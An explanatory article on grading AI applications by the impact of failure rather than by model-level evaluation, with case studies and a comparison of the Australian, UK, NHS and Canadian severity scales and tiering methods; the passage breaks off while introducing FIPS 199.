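# Classifying AI applications by the impact of failure, compared with evaluating the underlying model

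## Models, applications and the people a failure reaches

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) assess its risk in two main ways. One is to assign each application, meaning an AI system put to one use for particular people, to an impact tier according to the harm its failure could cause. The other is model-level evaluation, which tests what the model, the trained component inside the application, can do and how it behaves, without tying the tests to any single use.

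Evaluating a model is separate from classifying its applications by the impact of failure because one model can serve many products. A café and a bank may both use the same language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it. A wrong word has the same technical origin in the café's menu as in the bank's loan file, but the results are very different.

### Models, systems and applications

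People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and found the boundary between the two ambiguous. For today's neural networks, they propose defining a model narrowly, as its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system contains one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

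In a chatbot, for example, the trained parameters belong to the model. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions for every conversation) belongs to the system, as does a database from which the software fetches company documents. Filters that block certain inputs or outputs are also part of the system, though a filter may contain a small trained model of its own. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the parameters, so it changes the model.

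A system can also include people. Under a 2019 framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many laws borrow, humans could supply a system's inputs or carry out its outputs. Sun and colleagues point out that software that calculates a credit score and the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan would then form a hybrid system. This wider definition is more useful for studying failure because a person who checks an output can stop an error before it reaches anyone.

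The distinction between a model and an application mattered in a criminal case in September 2025, when a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the ability to generate sexual content was inherent in that model. The court looked instead at the developers' changes to the system prompt, their configuration of safety constraints and their design of the interaction. The case depended on why the app produced explicit content regularly and at scale, so neither side needed to dispute what the model could do.

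Companies' own documents also don't separate models from applications consistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and moved to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. Readers therefore have to check the document's contents, not just its title, to learn what a published test covered.

An application is narrower than a system in that it has a purpose and a setting. EU law uses the term "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The setting can matter more than the technology. The OECD's *What is AI?* gives decisions about public benefits as an example of a context that may raise more significant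 concerns than others, and adds that a simple system can still carry risk.

### Who stands where

The provider develops a model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer puts the system to use. A product often has two providers, because one company trains the model and another builds a system around it. EU law calls the second company a downstream provider. The customer is the person or organisation that buys or contracts for the application, and is usually also the deployer.

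The end-user operates the application or reads its output. An affected person is anyone who bears the consequences, whether or not they use the application. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a widely used voluntary framework for managing AI risk, lists end users separately from "potentially impacted individuals and communities". This distinction matters because an assessment that covers only users will overlook a loan applicant whose file a bank employee runs through software.

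Four applications illustrate the roles. Suppose a software company builds all four on the same language model and sells each application to its deployer, who is therefore also the customer.

| Application | Deployer and customer | End-user | Others affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting advertising copy | A café | The employee who writes the menu and adverts | People who buy on the strength of the advert |
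| Answering shoppers' questions | A retailer | The shopper | Anyone the shopper buys for |
| Summarising patient records | A hospital | The clinician | The patient and the patient's family |
| Screening credit applications | A bank | The loan officer | The applicant and the applicant's household |

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that organisations developing an AI system often have no information about how others may use it. It also warns that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered.

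### One error in four places

One mistake a model can make is adding a plausible detail that is not in the source document it was given.

In the advertising application the detail might be that the café's eggs are free range. The employee may notice and delete it. If not, some people pay for something they did not get, and the café may have to answer for the claim. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the country's consumer and competition regulator told firms in November 2026 that they remain accountable for what their AI tools tell the public, including tools they bought from an outside provider. The maximum penalty for a business under the Fair Trading Act is NZ$600,000, and each separate breach may bring its own. For most buyers, though, the loss is the price of a breakfast. (A false statement about allergens would be another matter,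 which is a reason to look at what the copy is about before calling the whole application harmless.)

For the retailer, the added detail might be a refund policy that does not exist. An airline's chatbot made a similar error in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, read in a chatbot's answer on Air Canada's website that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's adjudicator held the company responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot's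 technology, so the case shows the consequences of a wrong answer but is not evidence about language models in particular. The person affected was the end-user, who had no reason to doubt the answer and spent money because of it, and the harm could be remedied with money.

A false detail in a patient's record is harder to undo. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening after an AI-generated summary, which also contained a fake hospital address, wrongly recorded diabetes and suspected heart disease. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error. Even if so, the application failed, because the human check is part of the system. An unnecessary screening invitation is a mild result, but other errors of this type could change treatment. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one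 AI-written note that replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, and another that recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The patient may never see the note, and later clinicians may rely on it.

Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise an applicant's statements, and the summary includes a missed loan payment that isn't in them. The loan officer refuses the application. The bank loses the interest on one loan, which it will hardly notice, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. The applicant did not choose the software, did not see its output, and may not learn why they were refused. If the same error recurs across thousands of files, the bank may turn away many people who would have repaid.

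The model makes the same mistake in all four applications, but they differ in who relies on the output, whether anyone checks it first, and how easily the affected person can discover and reverse the damage. A test that counts how often the model adds unsupported details would give the same figure for all four.

### Failure, severity and likelihood

Wrong output is the most familiar failure, but an application can fail in other ways. Its output can be unsafe even when it is exactly what the user requested, as with AlienChat. It can go offline, which would leave the café without a slogan but may leave a hospital ward waiting for discharge letters. It can also work well for most people and badly for some. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) quotes a person with learning and speech difficulties who was trying to order a prescription: "this AI system won't understand me like a real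 human". The application could have an excellent average accuracy score even if that person goes without medicine. An application with permission to act can also do something nobody authorised. For instance, if the retailer's chatbot can issue refunds, it might pay one that the rules don't allow.

Some failures involve no defect in the model. US bank regulators say in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a sound model with accurate outputs can still present high risk if people misapply it. A model that summarises medical notes well for a clinician may be a poor basis for an insurer's decision.

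Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and likelihood is how probable it is. EU law defines risk as the combination of the two, and NIST uses nearly the same definition. Keeping them separate avoids the common mistake of treating the most frequent failure as the most serious. Suppose the retailer's chatbot misstates the refund policy once in 500 conversations, and the hospital's tool adds a false diagnosis once in 50,000 summaries. The chatbot fails a hundred times as often, but one of the hospital tool's errors could lead to the wrong treatment. Impact tiers lean towards severity for this reason, although some scoring formulas also include likelihood.

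Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Researchers at Imperial College London built an application that drafts hospital discharge summaries with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and studied it on 1,294 real hospital stays. They designed the drafts for a clinician to review and edit before signing off. The inherent risk is that of an unchecked draft entering the record, while the residual risk depends on how well the clinician checks it. The Next Web observes that these tools produce fluent, plausible notes, so a busy clinician glancing over them can miss an error. Doctors' organisations had a similar worry about a comparable tool, which a London hospital trust has used since August 2025 and which the NHS plans to introduce nationally. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge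 summary tool* reports that they asked for more evidence of its safety before wider use.

The term "inherent risk" can mean different things in different industries, such as banking and health care. In the Federal Reserve guidance, it refers to properties of the model such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs.

### Where impact tiers came from

Classifying technology by the consequences of its failure is older than modern AI. Safety engineers did it for industrial electronics under the standard IEC 61508 and for cars under ISO 26262. They ask how severe a harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether someone could still control the situation. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to language models in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*. Their impact level corresponds to severity, and an application's degree of autonomy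 corresponds to controllability, because a person who must approve each output can still intervene. US government agencies do something similar for information security. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard from 2004, they rate information systems low, moderate or high according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. NIST also drew on this field when it defined AI risk, adapting part of its definition from the federal government's information policy, OMB Circular A-130.

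Banks developed a similar approach through their use of statistical models. US regulators had examination guidance on credit scoring models by 1997 and general guidance on model risk from 2011. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (Orrick, 2026) reports that the agencies replaced both on 17 April 2026. Under the new guidance, the depth of oversight depends on a model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much the output matters to business decisions, measured for example by portfolio size) with purpose. The guidance also states that similar models at two banks may present different risks, which is the central idea of impact tiering. However, it defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, which fits a bank's losses better than the harm to a refused applicant. It also excludes generative AI, so a credit-screening application built on a language model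 falls outside its scope, although the agencies still expect a bank's own governance to cover such tools.

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the original 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by level of risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models, including the large language models that companies build into many products.

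## How the consequences of a failure are graded

Most people would agree that a false diagnosis in a patient's record is worse than a false refund policy, but an organisation with dozens of AI applications has to make finer distinctions and be able to explain them afterwards. Assessors therefore follow the same steps for each application. They describe the use, list the ways it can fail, identify who would be affected by each failure and how it would harm them, and grade that harm on a fixed scale.

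### From a use to a harm

Every later step depends on the description of how the system will be used. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because it has too many possible applications to assess at once. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from work on self-driving cars, where it means a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. For a hospital's summarising tool, the description would cover which records the tool reads, who reads the summary, and whether that person prescribes drugs based on it.

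Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* rules, agencies start the assessment while designing an application, finish it before deployment, and update it whenever the application's scope, usage or operation changes materially.

The list of failures should be specific. "The summary may be inaccurate" is too broad to grade because it covers errors with very different consequences. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found one AI-written draft that reported a pelvic scan as normal when it was not, and 11 instances of invented outpatient follow-up. The wrong scan result could hide an injury, while an invented appointment might only lead to a phone call. The list should also include failures other than wrong output. In its *Inherent risk assessment* guidance, the Australian Government tells officials to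 consider misuse and malicious use as well as system failure.

Identifying who a failure could affect means considering both the end-user and those Khlaaf calls "model subjects", the people the output is about, such as a hospital's patients.

The harm is separate from the failure. If a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, the omission is the failure and an allergic reaction is the harm. The same omission can lead to several harms, or to none, depending on what the hospital's staff do next.

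### What makes one harm worse than another

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding guide to assessing AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, grades severity by the seriousness of the harm, its scope (how many people it reaches and for how long), and its reversibility.

The seriousness of a failure depends partly on the type of harm. Assessors commonly distinguish physical injury, psychological harm, financial loss, infringement of legal rights, loss of access to a service, and loss of privacy. One failure can cause several of these. If a faulty system stops someone's benefits, that person will lose money, may lose a legal entitlement, and may spend months in distress while appealing. A scale that covers several types of harm implies that certain amounts of each are equally serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial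 Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated society-wide risks, puts both 1 to 99 casualties and a direct financial loss of $1 million to $100 million at the third of five severity levels. Anyone who rejects that equivalence has reason to doubt grades based on it.

The number of people a failure affects can be hard to count. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging the actions of AI agents, separates what an action affects directly from what depends on the thing affected. An error in one patient's summary and an error in the template used for every summary each directly affect one file, but the whole hospital depends on the template.

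Two otherwise identical harms can differ in how long they last. A bank may correct a wrongly recorded missed payment the same afternoon or leave it on the applicant's file for years. Under HUDERIA, assessors also look for effects that build up when several systems serve the same purpose. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's faulty screening tool misses out on one job, but if most employers in the industry use that tool, the applicant may struggle to find work at all.

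For reversibility, *AURA-Eval* distinguishes restoring data from undoing the real-world consequences. A hospital can restore a deleted allergy entry to a patient's record in seconds, but that doesn't undo the harm if the patient has already received the drug. Privacy losses are often irreversible in this practical sense, because deleting a leaked file doesn't make people forget what they read in it.

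The same failure does more harm to people who are more vulnerable. A mistaken £200 charge might annoy one customer but cause another to miss a rent payment. Assessors using HUDERIA ask who would suffer a harm more acutely and who would need more help to recover from it, considering age, social position and the circumstances of the harm.

Early detection affects all three of HUDERIA's variables, although it isn't one of them. An error that nobody notices lasts longer, can reach more people, and may become impossible to reverse. Fluent text makes errors harder to notice. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes an AI-written summary of a patient's day which stated that blood pressure "remained within normal limits" when the monitoring data showed abnormally high readings. That reassurance gives a clinician a reason not to check the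 data, which they might have done if the summary had left blood pressure blank.

### The Australian government's consequence table

The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) gives officials a scale for grading consequences. The table in its *Appendix* describes five grades for each of eight risks. Four of the risks appear here in shortened form.

| Grade | Access to public services | Unfair discrimination | Harm to people, business or the environment | Privacy |
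|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Brief inconvenience, no real barrier | Almost no discernible effect | Glitches that do no real harm | Handling errors that expose nothing sensitive |
| Minor | Some people have short-term, reversible difficulty | A few people, in fairly isolated cases | Isolated incidents with a mild effect on the public | Limited sensitive data on a small group exposed |
| Moderate | Considerable difficulty for a modest number of users | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups | Noticeable negative effects on the public | A moderate amount of sensitive data breached |
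| Major | Extensive problems and ongoing delays, possibly in essential services | Major, tangible harm to individuals and several communities | Significant harm, with distress and perhaps lasting damage | Serious misuse of data on a large part of the population |
| Severe | Most users affected, essential services out of reach for long periods | Severe harm across a broad range of the population | Widespread, profound harm to broad parts of the public | Potential exposure of a vast number of people's data |

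The other four risks are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of people, security problems from the data, security problems from the system's design or sourcing, and damage to the government's reputation.

In the access column, the difference between minor and moderate depends largely on how much effort a barrier takes to fix. Staff fix a minor barrier once they find it, while a moderate one takes substantial effort and resources. A major problem may affect essential services and need outside technical help. The word "irreversible" appears only at the severe level. An official who knows the service could apply these distinctions with some confidence.

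The harm column is harder to use because its grades move from "mildly" to "noticeable", "significant" and "profound" with no criteria for telling them apart. The column also omits injury and death. Suppose an agency's application wrongly stops one family's payments and the family loses its home. The phrase "isolated incidents" suggests a rating of minor, while "potentially lasting damage" suggests major. Severe seems not to apply, because the harm does not affect broad segments of the public. The government describes the entries as illustrative, so an official may grade the case higher than the wording suggests. Under the guidance, uncertain officials should also choose the higher rating, which here would be at least major.

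The grades for reputation have the most concrete boundaries. A failure is minor if the government sees it as poor management, moderate if the opposition also sees failed management, and severe if a minister expresses a loss of confidence in the agency.

Officials grade these consequences with the agency's standard controls already counted, yet the Australian Government still calls the result inherent risk.

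### Scales centred on the organisation

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) uses numbers where the Australian table uses adjectives. Its five impact levels cover measures including effects on the organisation, its staff, its service users and its reputation.

| Level | Loss to the organisation | Delay in reaching a service | Cost to citizens | Rise in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
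| 1. Negligible | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour | Under £1,000 | Under 1% |
| 2. Minor | £10,000 to £50,000 | 1 to 4 hours | £1,000 to £5,000 | 1% to 2% |
| 3. Moderate | £50,000 to £200,000 | 4 to 8 hours | £5,000 to £20,000 | 2% to 4% |
| 4. Major | £200,000 to £1 million | 8 to 24 hours | £20,000 to £100,000 | 4% to 8% |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours | Over £100,000 | Over 8% |

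Numbers are easier to check than adjectives, but they can fit a particular use badly. A 25-hour delay counts as catastrophic whether people are waiting for a fishing licence or an ambulance. None of the bands covers injury or death, so the table doesn't help a team score a fatal error. However, the toolkit also includes a question about whether the application could affect anyone's physical or mental well-being, and under its guidance teams agree a score with stakeholders and experts for impacts they cannot quantify. A team can therefore still give a fatal error a 5.

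Suppose a business borrows this scale to assess a tool that ranks job applications, and the tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified people in a year. The business is the customer and its recruiters are the end-users; the applicants are neither. The business still fills its vacancies, perhaps with slightly weaker candidates, so its loss may be under £10,000. Nothing goes offline, and complaints hardly rise because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down. Unless a journalist reports the failure, the business's reputation doesn't suffer either. The failure is therefore negligible on all of these measures.

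For the applicants it may mean months of lost wages. If each of the 200 applicants loses £4,000, the cost to citizens is minor if the assessor counts one person's loss and catastrophic if the assessor counts the total of £800,000. The toolkit doesn't specify which to use. It also describes this cost as extra money that citizens have to spend, so a strict reader might leave out lost wages.

The customer and the end-user can also want different things from the same product. If the tool interviews applicants by chat, the employer is the customer and the applicant is the end-user. The employer may be happy for the tool to reject every borderline candidate, since there are plenty of others, but each borderline candidate wants a fair hearing. An assessment based only on customer satisfaction will miss this conflict.

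Another problem with measuring harm by reputation is that the grade depends on publicity. A rude but harmless chatbot reply that spreads on social media can score higher than a thousand wrongful rejections that nobody discovers.

One remedy is to grade the consequences for each group separately. *AI Harmonics* (2025) gives each stakeholder group its own severity value, so the employer's low figure would appear beside the applicants' higher one. The Australian method similarly uses the highest of its eight ratings as the overall rating, so a low score for reputation cannot cancel a high one for discrimination. If the tool's mistakes fell on applicants at random, though, they wouldn't count as discrimination, and the official would again have to rely on the vague harm column. HUDERIA suggests consulting people who have little influence over how a system is designed or used, a group that includes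 job applicants.

### Scales centred on injury

Safety engineers start with the harm to people and equipment. Khlaaf adapts four categories of failure from a US military standard for system safety. A minor failure causes an injury or a consequential error, but no long-term harm. A major failure causes injury or consequential error to a few people. A critical failure causes consequential error to many people, or involves discrimination or manipulation that may lead to mental or physical harm. A catastrophic failure causes death or permanent total disability. Each category also covers damage to property and the environment, but not to reputation. The hiring failure would probably be critical, the second-highest category, because 200 applicants were wrongly rejected, however little it cost the employer.

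Health services make finer distinctions between levels of harm. The clinical risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* grades harm by the type of injury, the number of patients and the prospect of recovery. It includes psychological harm, and places severe psychological trauma to one patient at the same level as a severe injury from which one patient should soon recover.

The scales differ widely on a single death.

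| Scale | One person dies | Several people die |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Catastrophic, the highest of four | Catastrophic |
| NHS | Major, the fourth of five | Catastrophic, the highest |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Substantial, the third of five | Substantial, up to 99 casualties |
| UK Government | No band; experts assign a score | No band; experts assign a score |
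| Australian Government | No specific wording | No specific wording |

Some of the difference between scales is reasonable, because a scale for risks to a whole society needs grades above a single death, and a hospital does not need one for economic collapse. Borrowing a scale without checking what it was designed to measure is risky.

### A missing drug allergy

A patient comes into hospital with an infection. The patient's record lists a serious penicillin allergy, but the AI-written summary of it leaves the allergy out, and the doctor reads the summary before prescribing.

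*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a note-taking tool on simulated medication histories and found 46 errors in 2,160 items, about 2%. One error recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known" and nine were wrong dates of birth, but the error rate counts all ten equally. Research on medical summaries has given severity little attention. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies found only one that analysed the risks to patients from a model's errors.

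The NHS scale grades a failure by its outcome. If a pharmacist spots the problem, or the patient has a rash that soon clears, the consequence is minor. If the patient has anaphylaxis, a sudden and potentially fatal allergic reaction, but recovers quickly, the consequence is considerable. If the patient dies, it is major. If a software fault has removed allergies from every summary and several patients die, it is catastrophic.

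A number of facts about the hospital affect which of these endings an assessor should expect:

- Whether the doctor sees the allergy anywhere else. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* points out that when the notes a doctor reads omit an allergy, the doctor has no warning at the moment of prescribing. Prescribing software that checks a separate allergy list would provide one, as long as the AI tool doesn't also write that list.
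- Whether anyone compares the summary with the record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered a note-taking tool safe provided that they examined each note before submitting it. They had been in the room with the patient. A doctor who has never met the patient can't notice that a fact is missing just by reading the summary.
- Whether the patient can speak up. An adult who is awake may mention the allergy. A small child, an unconscious patient or someone with advanced dementia probably won't.
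- Where the patient takes the drug. Staff on a ward can treat anaphylaxis at once, while a patient who takes the first tablet alone at home may not get help in time.
- Where the summary goes next. If the family doctor's system copies it, the omission could cause harm years later.

Immediate treatment lowers the severity of a drug reaction because it makes the reaction less harmful. A pharmacist's check lowers only the likelihood, since the reaction is just as dangerous if the check fails. An assessor who lowers both the severity grade and the likelihood score because of the pharmacist's check has counted one safeguard twice.

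### The worst outcome or the typical one

The assessor still has to choose which possible outcome to grade. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, reports 18,079 drug-allergy incidents that staff logged between 2005 and 2013. They included 13,071 near misses, 4,980 "other harms", 19 severe harms and 6 deaths. Most involved a drug to which the patient had a known allergy. These incidents predate AI summaries, and staff don't report everything, but the figures give some idea of how much outcomes vary. The typical incident was a near miss, and about one in 720 ended in severe harm or death.

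The UK toolkit lets teams either weight the possible outcomes or take the highest impact score. Suppose a team scores near misses at 1, other harms at 2, severe harms at 4 and deaths at 5, and weights each by its share of NICE's incidents. The average is 1.28, which rounds to 1 (negligible). If the team takes the highest score instead, the same failure gets a 5 (catastrophic). Averaging also treats one death as equal to five near misses, which few hospitals would knowingly accept.

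One reasonable argument for grading by the typical outcome is that an assessor can imagine a way for almost any application to cause a death. The café's advertising tool, for example, could wrongly describe a dish as nut-free, and a customer with an allergy could eat it. If every application got the top grade, the grades would not help anyone decide which to examine first. NICE also says that fewer than 10% of people who believe they are allergic to penicillin truly are, so many omissions of a penicillin allergy would do no harm.

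Nobody can tell from the record which omissions are harmless. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* reports that, in the files of 223 patients, the hospital system gave no severity for 91% of the reactions. Only four patients received the drug again, and one of them went into anaphylactic shock. More generally, the typical outcome is a poor guide to severity, because most working applications usually cause no harm.

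It is therefore better to grade severity by the worst credible outcome, provided that "credible" has limits. A narrower description of the use can set those limits. If the café's tool writes only slogans and staff write all the allergen information, a fatal allergic reaction is no longer a credible result of the tool's failure.

Under the *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), which governs safety assessments at the US Federal Aviation Administration, analysts don't have to choose a single outcome to grade. They rate the severity of each possible effect of a hazard separately and pair it with that effect's likelihood. They may ignore an effect whose probability is below one in 100 billion. For the missing allergy, a hospital using this method would record a common minor outcome and a rare major one, each with its own likelihood, so the near misses would not lower the severity recorded for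 the death.

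## How grades are combined into a tier

An organisation needs one tier for each application, so an assessor has to combine the grades for the different types of harm. The rule for combining them can change the result as much as the grades do. Suppose a hospital grades its summarising tool from 1 to 4 on four types of harm, and gives it 4 for injury to patients and 1 each for privacy, cost and reputation. Averaging the grades gives 1.75, which rounds to tier 2, but using the highest grade puts the tool in tier 4, the top tier. If the hospital also considers likelihood and thinks a fatal error is rare, the tool may end up in tier 3.

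Four methods are common, and organisations sometimes mix them.

| Method | Inputs | Rule | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scorecard | Answers to many questions, each worth points | Add the points and compare the total with fixed thresholds | A score, then a tier | Low scores on lesser matters can offset a high score on a serious one |
| Likelihood-by-severity matrix | One grade for likelihood and one for severity | Find the cell where the two grades meet | A colour or tier | A smaller risk can rank above a larger one |
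| Decision tree | Answers to a few questions in a set order | Follow the branches to the end | A tier | One early answer can settle the result |
| Highest single rating | A separate grade for each type of harm | Take the highest grade | A tier | Too many applications can reach the top tier |

### Weighted scorecards

Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian write in *Model risk tiering* that scorecards are the most common method in finance. They base this on their experience as consultants and former bank supervisors, not on a formal count. The banks they describe use three or four tiers. Some banks assign a tier to each combination of model and use, which is close to tiering applications, but more often they give each model one tier that accounts for all its uses.

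Their sample scorecard has four factors: materiality, regulatory exposure, the model's complexity, and how the bank operates it. The operational factor carries 10% of the total. Half of that depends on whether the model runs on an end-user computing platform, such as a spreadsheet, instead of an application that the IT department controls. The other half depends on the number of users, in four bands. For a model on an end-user platform with users in the second band, the calculation is:

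(1 × 50% + 2/4 × 50%) × 10% = 7.5%

The model therefore gets 7.5 points out of 100 for this factor. The bank adds the points for the other three factors in the same way. A total of 50 puts a model in tier 2, and 80 puts it in tier 1, the highest.

Another model in the sample scores 59, which would normally mean tier 2. But the bank uses it for capital stress testing, which checks whether a bank could survive a severe downturn, and the scorecard automatically puts models with that use in tier 1. The head of model risk can also add points by hand. One model has 33 points and receives 10 more, but 43 is still below the threshold for tier 2.

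Any weighted sum can understate the risk of a model that is dangerous in one respect and unremarkable in all the others, and overrides correct for this. Without the override, the stress-testing model's ordinary scores elsewhere would have kept it out of the top tier. However, an override only works for dangers that the designers anticipated.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government uses a much longer scorecard. Departments must complete it for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, lists 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points.

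| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The impact questions cover effects on people's rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health and economic interests, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover matters such as personal information, security classification and measures against bias.

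The total score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. These published ranges leave small gaps. For example, a score of 43 points is 25.4%, which falls between Levels I and II.

A system with full marks on every question about impact and on the question about the type of decision would have 52 + 8 = 60 points, or 35.5%, which is only Level II. To reach Level IV, it would also need nearly 70 of the 109 points available for its project, system, algorithm and data. In theory, a system with full marks in those four areas and none for impact or type of decision would have 109 points, or 64.5%, and would be in Level III.

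Neither extreme is likely in practice. The project questions also cover disadvantaged groups and people with disabilities, and a system that can seriously harm people will usually handle personal data, so a harmful system will pick up points outside the impact section. But the department would be relying on this correlation between harm and other points to put the system in the right level. The correlation fails for a simple system that uses little data to make a devastating decision.

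#### The deduction for safeguards

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. Ten of these points are for consultation and 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. A lower mitigation score has no effect.

A raw score of 135 (79.9%) puts a project in Level IV. If its mitigation score is high enough, its score falls to 135 × 0.85 = 114.75 (67.9%), which puts it in Level III. The same reduction moves any project with a raw score between about 127 and 149 from Level IV to Level III.

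Because of the cut-off, a single mitigation point can decide whether a project gets the deduction. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a project needs 62 points to get the full deduction and gets none with 61. In version 0.10.0 of the tool, a department got one point for logging each time staff overrode the system. If that question is still worth a point, a project with 61 points could move from Level IV to Level III by starting a log. The log may help staff notice errors, but it doesn't reduce the harm a wrong decision does to the person who receives it.

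Kiritz and colleagues advise banks to tier by inherent risk partly because counting safeguards can make tiers unstable. Weak oversight puts a model in a higher tier, the higher tier brings more oversight, and that oversight returns the model to a lower tier at the next review. Canada's rules limit this cycle because carrying out the measures a level requires doesn't change the level without a new assessment. But departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, so a project could start in Level IV, add safeguards and qualify for Level III before launch.

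#### When the answer is unknown

The Government of Canada tells teams to "select the lowest score option" if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team that isn't sure it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. But on risk questions the rule can understate the risk. A team that doesn't know whether a decision's effects are reversible, for example, has to score them as reversible.

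Suppose a project scores 80 points, or 47.3%, and the team can't yet answer five questions. If the true answers would add two points each, the project should score 90 points, or 53.3%, so it belongs in Level III but is placed in Level II. This error is most likely at the design stage, when the team knows least and is supposed to use the first assessment to decide which safeguards to build. The team will correct some of these answers in the second assessment, but not those that nobody has investigated, such as how well the system performs for people with several overlapping disadvantages.

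One argument for the rule is that giving every unknown the highest score would put many early designs in Level IV because they are unfinished, and might teach teams to guess instead of admitting they don't know. But a department could calculate the score twice, with the lowest and highest answers to the unknown questions. If both totals fall in the same level, the missing answers don't matter yet; otherwise, the team knows what to find out first. The Australian rule covered earlier, under which uncertain officials choose the higher rating, is also safer for the people affected.

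#### A completed assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the points add up for a real project. The department recalculates a person's employment insurance benefits when new information arrives or their circumstances change. This creates about 300,000 tasks a year, which rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the claims with no predicted change and concentrate on the others.

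The project scored 30 points, with 29 for mitigation, and was in Level I. At that level, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement. The team completed the form with version 0.10.0, so the maximum may not have been 169.

Data questions contributed 18 of the 30 points and impact questions only nine. The system got four points each for using personal information, drawing on several data sources and connecting to other IT systems. It got one point for its effect on claimants' economic interests, which the department rated as "little to no impact".

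The department describes the worst case as the model marking a claim unchanged when the claimant was due a higher benefit. Staff check a random sample of the claims marked unchanged, and officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but people who don't know they are underpaid have no reason to ask. According to the form, the model accurately identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%", but that figure doesn't show how many underpaid claimants it misses. An assessor who started with the worst case might well have rated the economic effect higher, although a few more points would probably have left the project in Level I.

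### Taking the highest rating

US federal agencies avoid the problem of offsetting scores when they classify information systems. Under FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), they rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately.

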